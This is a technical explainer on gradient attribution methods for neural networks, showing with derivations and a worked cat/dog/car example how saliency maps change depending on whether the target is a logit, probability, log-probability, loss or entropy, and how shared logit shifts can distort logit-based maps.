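# How Gradient Attributions Depend on the Chosen Output and Metric

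## What a gradient attribution is computed for

Gradient attribution is a family of techniques for explaining how a neural network arrived at a particular output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", an attribution method scores each pixel by how much it mattered to that result. The scores, laid over the photograph, form a saliency map. For a language model, the method scores the words of the prompt or parts inside the network. The scores are based on derivatives, which measure how fast an output would rise or fall if, for example, one pixel became slightly brighter. Nearly all the functions that make up a network are differentiable, so backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, can also compute these derivatives. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used such scores to see which spots on a retinal scan drove a network's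 grading of diabetic eye disease, and to catch a question classifier that treated the name "charles" as a trigger for the answer type yes/no.

A derivative is always taken of a single number, but networks produce many. The image classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) had 1000 outputs, one per class. A language model has one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) consider a network that takes an input x = (x_1, …, x_N) and produces outputs S_1(x), …, S_C(x). They define an attribution for output c as a list of N scores R^c_1, …, R^c_N, one per input feature. An attribution is therefore always for one output, or for some other single number derived from the outputs, rather than for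 the network's behaviour on x as a whole. That number is the *target*, and the function that computes it from the raw outputs is the *metric*.

### Logits, probabilities and losses

The last layer of a classifier produces one unnormalised score per class, called a *logit*, which can be any real number. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and car, whose logits for some photograph are 3, 2 and 0.

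| Quantity | Notation | Value for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | z_c | 3 |
| Probability (softmax) | p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j) | 0.705 |
| Log-probability | log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j) | −0.349 |
| Cross-entropy loss | L = −log p_y, with y the correct class | 0.349, if the photograph shows a cat |

If we alter the photograph so that the dog's logit rises from 2 to 3 and the other two stay the same, the cat's logit is still 3, but its probability falls from 0.71 to 0.49 because the dog's logit contributes to the softmax denominator. Adding 10 to all three logits changes every logit but leaves the probabilities the same. The first two rows of the table are therefore different quantities, although people call either one "the output for cat".

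The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For example, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained their image classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which compares the predicted probabilities with the true label. In a language model, the correct class is the token that actually came next in the text. Computing the loss requires a label, but one can compute a log-probability for any class. For the correct class, the log-probability and the cross-entropy loss differ only in sign.

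### The procedure

A user starts by fixing an input and a target T, then runs the network forward on that input and stores the activations of every layer. The backward pass begins at the output end with a short list of numbers, the derivatives of T with respect to each logit. The chain rule carries this list down through the layers to the input, where it yields

∂T/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂T/∂z_j) × (∂z_j/∂x_i).

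The last step turns these derivatives into scores by taking absolute values, multiplying by the input, or averaging over several runs, depending on the method.

The metric affects only the first factor in this formula. The second factor, the gradient of each logit, depends only on the network and the input. Choosing a metric therefore means choosing how to weight the logit gradients. When the metric is a single logit, the backward pass starts from a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for all the others, as a diagram in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) shows. Other metrics generally give non-zero weights to other classes too, so the gradients of those classes also contribute to the map, whether or not the user wants them to.

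The backward pass can also stop at a middle layer. The derivative of T with respect to an activation there scores an internal part of the network instead of a pixel, but it still requires choosing T.

### The class saliency map of 2013

The 2013 saliency map is the simplest case and the usual starting point. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image I_0 by their influence on the score of a class c. They motivated the method with a linear classifier, S_c(I) = w_c·I + b_c, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to I_0 a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function. The weights of that function are w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I_0, and one backward pass computes them all.

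A colour image has three values per pixel and therefore three derivatives, of which Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 for red, green and blue gets the score 0.7. This pixel score measures sensitivity, so the bright areas of the map are pixels where a small change would move the class score a lot. Ancona and colleagues object to the method because it discards the sign, which is needed to separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

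Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the logit, which they call the unnormalised class score, rather than the softmax probability. They give their reason earlier in the paper, where they synthesise an image that maximises the network's output for one class. A probability can be raised by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted the optimisation to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried the probability and found the images less striking. They use the logit again for the saliency maps without a separate argument. The point about probabilities also applies to a single gradient, because the softmax denominator includes the other logits. It is less clear that this counts against the probability, since somebody who wants to know why the network scored "cat" above "dog" may well want the dog's score in the calculation.

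The first evidence for the maps came from using them to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to seed a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the resulting object for each of the top five predicted classes, and entered the boxes in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from location data. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, and it shows that the maps tend to fall on objects. It is weaker evidence that maps for different classes differ, because any map that finds the object will score well on a picture with a single prominent object.

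Four years before Simonyan and colleagues used the logit, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined an "explanation vector" as a gradient of class probability. For two classes, it is the gradient of the positive class's probability. For more than two, it is the gradient of the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, so a positive entry marks a feature whose increase would lower the predicted class's probability. Simonyan and colleagues cite this work as a similar technique, though its target is different, and neither paper compares maps made with the two targets.

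### Other ways of turning derivatives into scores

The plain gradient uses the signed derivatives without further processing. Words cannot vary continuously, so in language models the derivative is taken with respect to a word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language models, describes the plain gradient in this form and lets the target be "the model's output logit or loss function".

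Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with an investment whose final capital is 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2. An investor deciding where to put new money needs the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, which rank the second asset higher. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first asset and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, so the first would rank higher. They call scores like the derivatives local and scores like these products global.

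Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of signal, typically a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies each component i of the average by x_i − x′_i. In practice, 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the average. The scores add up to the target's value at x minus its value at x′, a property called *completeness*. The paper illustrates why averaging helps with the function f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the plain gradient is zero, although the function has risen by 1 since the baseline x′ = 0. Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1, which accounts for the whole rise. Completeness also means that the scores are in the target's units, so they are shares of a change in probability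 or in logit, depending on which is the target.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer of an image network, where the activations form a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class logit over each grid to get one weight per feature map, then compute the weighted sum of the maps. They set negative values to zero because they want only regions that raise the class's score. They also use words of an image caption and answers to questions about a picture as targets instead of a class score.

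DeconvNet and guided backpropagation change how the backward pass treats the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation lets the backward signal through a ReLU if the unit's *forward* input was positive. Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet, which starts from one chosen activation and reverses the network's operations back to the pixels, lets the signal through if the *backward* signal is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, requires both to be positive. The resulting pictures are much sharper, but as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, neither procedure computes a true gradient. A user of guided backpropagation still has to pick a class, but the map is not the derivative of that class's score and depends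 very little on which class the user picks.

### Method, reference input and target

For a given network and input, three choices determine an attribution: the method, the reference input if the method uses one, and the target. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a similar scheme for explanations that remove features instead of computing gradients. Its three choices are how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to analyse (such as the probability of the true class or the loss), and how to summarise the effects. These choices can be combined in any way, but all three must be made to fully specify an explanation.

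For gradient attributions, the choice of reference input, or baseline, is slightly harder to separate from the choice of target. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline at which the network's score is near zero. This is sensible for a probability, which they had in mind, since they define the network as a function with values between 0 and 1. For a logit, zero is not a special value. One can still vary the target while holding the method and baseline fixed, and the discussion below covers only the effect of that change.

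Papers differ in which output they use to compute gradient attributions. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, defines its score S_c as either a logit or a softmax probability and uses the same symbol for both. More recent papers tend to state their choice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes logit gradients as more common but uses the negative log-probability, so that its attributions match the theory of training it builds on. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for scoring the internal components of language models, uses logits, partly because the gradient through the softmax vanishes when the model assigns the next token a probability near 1. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the probability, as the original Integrated Gradients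 does. A rerun on the logit did worse in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by an average of 0.129 on a benchmark score called DiffID, though the ranking of the compared methods stayed the same. The paper's explanation is that saturated logits give tiny or unstable gradients.

These last two papers trace vanishing gradients to opposite quantities. Both may be right about their own case, since one concerns propagation from a single confident prediction and the other concerns an average over a path of images. But a user who read only one would learn the wrong general rule.

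Someone who wants to know what influenced a particular output already has a target, so none of this is a problem for them. It becomes a problem when a saliency map is used as evidence about the network itself. Sundararajan and colleagues distinguished their own aim, measuring the importance of input features to a prediction, from research that interprets the representations captured by neurons. Readers of heatmaps are often less careful, and may conclude that a network represents ears because its map for "cat" highlights them. But choosing a different target can change the scores while the photograph, the weights and every activation of the forward pass stay the same. It is therefore unclear whether such scores are evidence of what the network represents.

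## How the gradient differs between logit, probability, log-probability, loss and logit difference

The derivative of the softmax gives the weights on the logit gradients for all the common targets. Here ∇z_j denotes the gradient of class j's logit, the vector of its derivatives with respect to the inputs x_1, …, x_N. The formulas are the same for derivatives with respect to the activations of a middle layer.

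### The softmax derivative

Let Z be the sum Σ_j exp(z_j), so that p_c = exp(z_c)/Z. Raising the logit of c itself increases both the numerator and the denominator, and the quotient rule gives

∂p_c/∂z_c = (exp(z_c)·Z − exp(z_c)·exp(z_c)) / Z² = p_c(1 − p_c).

Raising the logit of some other class j increases only the denominator:

∂p_c/∂z_j = −exp(z_c)·exp(z_j) / Z² = −p_c p_j.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) combines the cases i = c and i ≠ c into ∂p_c/∂z_i = p_c(δ_ic − p_i), where δ_ic is 1 if i = c and 0 otherwise. Summed over i, these derivatives equal zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Equivalently, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

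### From the softmax to each target

The log-probability has the simplest gradient after the logit itself. Since log p_c = z_c − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to z_j is exp(z_j)/Z = p_j, we get

∇log p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j.

The sum is a weighted mean of all the logit gradients, including c's own, with the probabilities as weights. Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can also write ∇z_c as Σ_j p_j ∇z_c and merge the two terms:

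∇log p_c = Σ_j p_j (∇z_c − ∇z_j).

Each bracket is the gradient of the logit difference between c and one other class. The log-probability gradient is therefore a weighted sum of these gradients, with more weight on the more probable alternatives to c.

The probability gradient is p_c times this, because the derivative of log p_c with respect to p_c is 1/p_c:

∇p_c = p_c Σ_j p_j (∇z_c − ∇z_j).

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same formula for whole Grad-CAM heatmaps. The formula carries over because Grad-CAM only averages and adds gradients until its last step. In Cai's example, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the Grad-CAM map for the tiger cat's logit also highlights the boxer, but the map for the tiger cat's probability does not. In the formula, the probability map subtracts a share of the boxer's map.

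If c is the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss L is −∇log p_c. Lerma and Lucas derive this too, but their equation relating the probability to the loss, ∂p_c/∂x = −∂exp(L)/∂x, has a sign error. Since p_c = exp(−L), the right-hand side should be ∂exp(−L)/∂x. The printed version points in the right direction but is too large by a factor of 1/p_c².

The log-odds of c, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), compare its probability with that of all other classes together. Their derivative with respect to p_c is 1/(p_c(1 − p_c)), so

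∇log-odds_c = ∇log p_c / (1 − p_c) = ∇z_c − Σ_{j≠c} [p_j/(1 − p_c)] ∇z_j.

The fractions in square brackets are the probabilities that the other classes would have if we removed c from the softmax. Wang and Wang (2022) reached the same expression in *Why Not Other Classes?* while looking for a way to contrast one class with the rest. They call it "weighted contrast" and don't identify it as the log-odds gradient. The probability gradient is p_c(1 − p_c) times the weighted contrast. Wang and Wang call the two equivalent in one proposition, but use the more exact "proportional" in later equations.

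Finally, the logit difference between c and a foil f has the gradient ∇z_c − ∇z_f, which does not involve the probabilities.

| Target | Weight on ∇z_c | Weight on ∇z_j, for each other class j |
|---|---|---|
| Logit z_c | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability log p_c | 1 − p_c | −p_j |
| Probability p_c | p_c(1 − p_c) | −p_c p_j |
| Loss, true class c | −(1 − p_c) | p_j |
| Log-odds of c | 1 | −p_j/(1 − p_c) |
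| Logit difference z_c − z_f | 1 | −1 for the foil f, 0 for the rest |

The weights add up to zero in every row except the first, which is the raw logit. An input that raises all the logits at the same rate therefore gets a score of zero for all the other targets, but may get a large score for the raw logit.

### A worked example

Take a classifier with three inputs u, v and w and the logits

- cat: 3u + v + 2w
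- dog: 3u − v + 2w
- car: 3u − 2w

At u = v = w = 1 the logits are 6, 4 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.876 for cat, 0.118 for dog and 0.006 for car. The gradients of the logits are their coefficients: (3, 1, 2) for cat, (3, −1, 2) for dog and (3, 0, −2) for car. The probability-weighted mean of these gradients is (3, 0.757, 1.976), and subtracting it from the cat's gradient gives (0, 0.243, 0.024).

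| Target | u | v | w | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 3 | 1 | 2 | u, w, v |
| Cat log-probability | 0 | 0.243 | 0.024 | v, w, u |
| Cat probability | 0 | 0.213 | 0.021 | v, w, u |
| Cat log-odds | 0 | 1.953 | 0.190 | v, w, u |
| Cat minus dog | 0 | 2 | 0 | v, then u and w level |
| Cat minus car | 0 | 1 | 4 | w, v, u |

Input u has the largest score for the cat logit and a score of zero for the other metrics. Raising u by one unit raises all three logits by three units, so no probability changes. The term 3u is a *common component* of the logits, so its gradient is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. Lerma and Lucas describe the general case, in which the probability gradient is zero while the logit gradient can be any size. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*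 that adding the same function to all of a network's logits can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

Input v has the smallest score for the cat's logit but the largest for the cat's probability. It raises the cat's logit by only one unit, but it also lowers the dog's logit by one, and the dog has nearly all of the remaining probability.

Input w raises the cat's logit twice as fast as v does, but it raises the dog's logit by the same amount, so the difference between cat and dog doesn't change. It increases the difference between cat and car by four units, which is why it ranks first for cat minus car. This adds little to the cat's probability, because the car's probability was only 0.6% to begin with. Changing each input in turn from 1 to 1.1 confirms the order. The cat's probability rises from 0.876 to 0.895 for v and to 0.877 for w, and stays the same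 for u.

In its second form, the log-probability gradient combines the two foils as 0.118 times the cat-minus-dog gradient (0, 2, 0) plus 0.006 times the cat-minus-car gradient (0, 1, 4). These weights change with the probabilities. If the car's probability were more than two thirds of the dog's, w would exceed v in the log-probability map, even with the same logit gradients.

Real networks show a similar difference between the logit and the probability. Wang and Wang tested nine image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel slightly in the direction of a gradient's sign. Following the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the classifiers' accuracy more than following any other gradient they tried. Following the logit gradient raised the logit but did not reliably raise the probability or accuracy. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in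 *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. They also learned from Wang and Wang that the limit on each pixel's change had been 0.003, not the 0.001 stated in the original paper.

The toy classifier suggests why. A short step along the cat's logit gradient (3, 1, 2) mostly changes u, which does not affect the probability, so the log-probability rises less than a third as fast as it would for a step of the same length along the log-probability's own gradient.

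### Every increasing function of the probability gives the same map

In the table, the rows for log-probability, probability and log-odds have different sizes but the same proportions: v's score is about 10.3 times w's in each. This holds for any network. Let f be an increasing function with a positive derivative, and take f(p_c) as the target. By the chain rule,

∇f(p_c) = f′(p_c) ∇p_c.

At a given input, f′(p_c) is a single positive number that multiplies every score. All such targets therefore rank the inputs in the same order, and their saliency maps look identical once the software rescales them to a common brightness range, as it usually does. For the cat, the factors are 1 for the probability, 1.14 for the log-probability and 9.18 for the log-odds. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026), a paper on training objectives for language models, gives the corresponding result for the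 logits. If the training objective is any function of the correct token's probability, its gradient with respect to the logits is a single number times the same list, which has p_j for each wrong token and p_c − 1 for the correct one.

A decreasing function, such as the loss for class c, reverses the sign of every gradient value. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values, so their maps would not change. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so with the signs reversed it would show the regions that the original map leaves out.

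The raw logit equals log p_c + log Z, and log Z also varies with the input, so the logit is not a function of p_c alone. Its gradient is the log-probability gradient plus the probability-weighted mean of the logit gradients, Σ_j p_j ∇z_j, which is the same for every class. In the example, this mean is (3, 0.757, 1.976), about fifteen times as long as the log-probability gradient, so the cat's logit map consists almost entirely of a term that also appears in the dog and car maps.

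The logit difference z_c − z_f is a function of p_c/p_f, a ratio that p_c alone does not determine when there are three or more classes. With two classes, p_f = 1 − p_c, so p_c determines the ratio and the logit difference equals the log-odds of p_c. In a two-class problem, the gradients of all these targets except the raw logit are therefore scalar multiples of one another.

Lerma and Lucas tried Grad-CAM with probabilities and log-probabilities on an ImageNet classifier and reported that the maps in their example barely differed. For Grad-CAM, this follows from their own formulas, although they treat it as an experimental finding. Any visible difference must come from rounding or from how the maps are displayed. They did see a difference with a variant of Grad-CAM that combines gradients from a sequence of inputs. The proportionality does not cover that case because f′(p_c) changes from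 one input to the next.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used Integrated Gradients to score the prompt tokens of 120 questions for their effect on the tokens that a language model generated in reply. The rankings for the log-probability and the probability had a correlation of only 0.47, where 1 would mean identical orders. Nguyen attributes this to the fact that the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the token's own probability, but multiplying all the scores by one positive number cannot change their order. The likelier cause is that Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many inputs, with a different p_c at each.

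Adding up the gradients of several predictions can have the same effect. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the training documents responsible for a language model's answer. It differentiates with respect to the model's parameters instead of its inputs, but the cross-entropy gradient is still 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds. A document's gradient combines those of its tokens, so under cross-entropy the tokens that the model predicts confidently contribute almost nothing. In one case, the document that contained the answer ranked 582nd out of 1000 with cross-entropy and first with negative log-odds.

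### Small gradients and the choice of the logit

The factor 1 − p_c is also a common reason to prefer the logit. When the network is nearly certain of c, the weights in the log-probability gradient are all close to zero. For this reason, *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying data from several sources when some of it is missing, scores pieces of evidence by the logit of the predicted class. It warns that the negative log-probability may underestimate informative evidence.

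The underestimate matters when comparing scores across inputs or against a fixed threshold, but within one input it affects all the scores equally. Dividing by 1 − p_c removes it and gives the log-odds gradient, in which the chosen class always has weight 1 and the other classes' weights add up to −1. Switching to the raw logit also removes it, but drops the gradients of all the other classes. In the cat example, the log-odds would restore the size of the scores and keep v ranked highest, whereas the logit would rank u highest.

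A probability extremely close to 1 also causes a practical problem, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Cai shows a photograph that a network classified as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. Cai fixes this by using the sum z_c + log p_c as the target. The gradient of this sum does not vanish, but it contains the full logit gradient, including the common component. For the cat, the gradient of the sum would be (3, 1.243, 2.024), with the inputs in the same order as for the raw logit.

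### The loss when the label is not the predicted class

So far, the label in the loss has been the class with the highest probability. The gradient of the loss is Σ_j p_j ∇z_j − ∇z_y for any label y, but the scores depend heavily on the choice of y.

| Label | Loss | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.133 | 0 | −0.243 | −0.024 |
| Dog | 2.133 | 0 | 1.757 | −0.024 |
| Car | 5.133 | 0 | 0.757 | 3.976 |

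A positive entry means raising the input raises the loss. If the photograph shows a dog, the score of v is about seven times as large as before and has the opposite sign, because v raises the cat's logit and lowers the dog's. The score of w stays the same, because w affects the cat's and dog's logits equally. If the photograph shows a car, w has the largest score, because it lowers the car's logit and raises the other two.

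A loss map therefore explains the label, and explains the prediction only when the two agree. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, the gradient of the training loss shows what affects the probability of "dog". In this example, v ranks highest in both the "dog" and "cat" maps, but the order changes for the label "car". Lerma and Lucas avoid the problem by comparing the gradients only on correctly classified inputs. *GAUGE* avoids it by using the predicted class as the label in the loss it considers as an alternative to the logit, so that loss needs no true label.

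The scores for a wrong prediction also tend to be larger. The absolute values of the weights on the logit gradients add up to 2(1 − p_y), which is 0.25 for the label cat, 1.76 for dog and 1.99 for car. Misclassified examples therefore usually contribute much more than their share to the average size of the loss gradients over a dataset.

### Targets computed from the whole distribution

Some targets do not single out a class at all. Entropy, H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j, measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, and is zero when the network is certain. *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026), on agents that find their way by following verbal instructions, derives its gradient in order to pick out the steps at which an agent should adapt. The softmax derivative gives

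∂H/∂z_j = −p_j (log p_j + H).

The sign of the entropy's gradient with respect to class j's logit depends on whether class j is more or less likely than exp(−H). In the example H is 0.399, so the threshold is 0.67. Raising the cat's logit concentrates the distribution and lowers the entropy, while raising the dog's or the car's does the opposite. The weights on the three logit gradients are −0.233, 0.205 and 0.028, which give scores of (0, −0.439, −0.112). Input v still has the largest score in magnitude, but it is now about four times w's instead of ten. The car has more weight than before because log p_j is large in magnitude for unlikely classes.

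The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If q is a fixed reference distribution, the gradient of the divergence Σ_j q_j log(q_j/p_j) weights class j's logit gradient by p_j − q_j. Lerma and Lucas's formula for the cross-entropy loss gives the same weights when the label is a distribution over classes, because the divergence and the loss differ only by a constant. If q gives each of the three classes a probability of one third, the scores are (0, 0.757, 1.310), with w ahead of v. The car's probability is much further below one third than the dog's, and w is the input that lowers the car's probability.

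The KL divergence is not symmetric, so one also has to specify its direction. Swapping p and q gives Σ_j p_j log(p_j/q_j), which for this q equals log 3 − H. Its scores are (0, 0.439, 0.112), the entropy's scores with the signs reversed, so v ranks first again.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) defines three kinds of token scores: one for the logit of a chosen token, one for the model's confidence, which it relates to entropy, and one for the full predicted distribution. It groups all earlier gradient methods with the first kind because they explain a single number. That grouping is too coarse, since the log-probability is also a single number and its gradient contains the gradient of every logit. The full distribution does need separate treatment if the goal is to find which tokens would change the prediction in any way. The KL divergence between the current prediction, held fixed, and the prediction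 after a small change to the input measures such changes. Distinguishing the tokens requires its second derivatives, because the divergence is zero before the change and cannot be negative, which makes its gradient there zero for every token.

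## Why predictions do not fix the gradient of a single logit

In the cat, dog and car example, all three logits contained the term 3u. This term gave u the highest score for the cat logit but had no effect on any probability. Another network could omit the term, or have a different one in all three logits, and still make the same predictions. Even a complete record of a classifier's predictions is therefore not enough to work out the gradient of any single logit.

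### Adding the same function to every logit

Let g be any function of the input x, and add g(x) to every logit. The softmax then gives

exp(z_c + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = exp(g)·exp(z_c) / (exp(g)·Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_c.

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged at every input, because the factor exp(g) cancels in the softmax. This property is called *shift invariance*, and it holds however g varies with the input. But each logit gradient changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g.

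In the example, we can add g = −3u − v + 3w:

| Class | Original logit | Logit after adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3u + v + 2w | 5w |
| Dog | 3u − v + 2w | −2v + 5w |
| Car | 3u − 2w | −v + w |

The gradient of the cat logit was (3, 1, 2) and is now (0, 0, 5), so its map highlights only w. A suitable g could give the cat logit any other gradient. The differences between logits do not change, because the same g is added to every logit. The cat logit minus the dog logit has the gradient (0, 2, 0) in both networks.

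Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" and may be uninformative about how the network classifies. They say this affects work including Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps, Grad-CAM and an earlier method of their own, and they advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients.

They also argue that loss gradients are unreliable, but for a different reason. Adding a small, rapid ripple ε·sin(mx) to the loss changes its value by at most ε but its slope by up to mε, which is 10 when ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000. This argument is about smoothness and applies to the gradient of any function. The ripple also changes the predictions slightly, whereas adding g to the logits doesn't change them at all.

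In the original example, input u raises every logit at the same rate and so has no effect on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas consider two such inputs or hidden activations, which raise all the logits at rates K_1 and K_2. Neither affects any probability, but the one with the larger rate ranks higher in a logit map. They point out that two training runs could produce equivalent classifiers with K_1 much larger than K_2 in one and much smaller in the other. They don't show such a pair of trained networks, so how often this happens is an open question.

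### An altered network with the same predictions

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Its last pooling layer produces a small grid of activations for each feature map. They added up the activations in the top-left cell of every grid, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to all the logits. This required no retraining, unlike an earlier attack that fine-tuned a network to distort its explanations.

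The altered network makes the same predictions as the original. In the three examples that Lerma and Lucas show, its Grad-CAM maps for the logit concentrate on the upper left corner, whether the class is a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The maps for the probability are the same as before. This follows from the algebra for any image, so three examples are enough.

It is harder to explain why the distortion appears in the corner. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which discards information about position, so the added term should raise every feature map's weight by the same amount. The heatmap should then become brighter wherever the total activation is high, not just in the corner. Multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell would highlight the corner, so the software may have done this instead of averaging.

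Lerma and Lucas suggest that an attacker could upload an altered network to a public repository to undermine confidence in it. Tests of its predictions would not reveal the change, and further training would not remove it, because the loss does not depend on the added term. They contrast this with a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark on the photographs. A map that highlights the watermark reveals a real fault in that classifier, but the altered VGG19 does not use the corner to classify images.

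The same freedom exists in the weights of a network's last layer. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) studies class activation maps, which add up the feature maps using the last layer's weights for one class. Adding δ to every class's weight on one feature map raises all the logits equally, but it also makes that feature map contribute more to the heatmap. Subtracting a large δ can turn positive weights negative and erase regions from the heatmap. Oh and Noh treat this as a second kind of distortion, though it is the same shift with the opposite sign.

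Their remedy is to train a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and compute the maps from it. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, this raised the rate of correct classification and localisation from 37.04% to 44.68% with VGG-16, but lowered it from 41.14% to 40.34% with ResNet-50 and from 34.57% to 33.72% with InceptionV3. The gains are less consistent than they claim in the abstract. The new layer also does not make the prediction, so its maps explain a different function from the one that classified the image.

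Shift invariance can also interfere with training. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses a penalty based on attribution maps to discourage reliance on the background around an object. Training can change single-logit maps without changing the predictions, which makes the penalty less effective, so the paper uses maps of logit differences instead.

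### Logits as densities of the data

If logit gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks often outline the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also describe how probable the image is. They define a joint density of images and classes,

p(x, y = i) = exp(z_i(x)) / N,

where N is a normalising constant that does not depend on x. Bayes' rule then gives the usual softmax for the probability of class i given x. If all the classes are equally common, log p(x | y = i) equals z_i(x) plus a constant. The gradient of the cat's logit is therefore the direction in which the image becomes more typical of cats, according to this implicit density.

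The raw logit equals log p_c + log Z, where Z is the softmax denominator (see the previous section). Under the density reading, log Z is the log-density of the image regardless of its class, up to a constant. Adding g to every logit changes this density but not the probability of each class given the image.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients look structured because the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network in four ways on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was standard training. The second used *score matching*, which brings the gradient of the model's log-density closer to that of the data by lowering the logit for noisy copies of an image relative to the original and penalising large gradients. The third, "anti-score-matching", pushes the density away from the data,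 and the fourth only penalises large gradients.

To check the densities, they started from random images, followed the gradient to increase a class's logit, and had an independently trained classifier label the resulting images. The last column gives the percentage of these images that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
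|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

To compare the gradients, Srinivas and Fleuret ranked pixels by relevance using each network's logit gradients, replaced the least relevant ones with the image's mean value, and measured the remaining accuracy. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and their gradient maps also looked clearer. The anti-score-matched network kept the least accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, were similar.

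These results support a link between the density and the appearance of the gradients, but they do not show that the density is the cause. Score matching includes a gradient penalty, and the penalty alone gave the best generated images, so smoother gradients may account for much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret instead interpret this result as the penalty indirectly improving the density, but they do not explain why it would. The standard network also assigned noisy images a higher density than real ones, which is hard to reconcile with a close match to the data. Srinivas and Fleuret only conjecture why standard training would produce such a match, suggesting that it may implicitly penalise large gradients.

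Other settings of score matching lost less accuracy, though none matched the standard network's 78.01%. One setting reached 75.37% accuracy, and 85.64% of its generated images were recognised. Another reached 71.37% accuracy, but only 40.72% of its generated images were recognised, a smaller share than for the standard network. Score matching therefore does not reliably improve the density.

Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the standard network's input. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks preserved its accuracy better than its own gradients did. They count this in favour of those two networks' gradients, but it also suggests that maps score well on this test for locating the object in general, rather than for describing the particular network.

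The choice of target also matters in pixel-removal tests. The change in a logit after removing pixels is the log of a ratio between two implicit densities, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### What a shared shift encodes in trained networks

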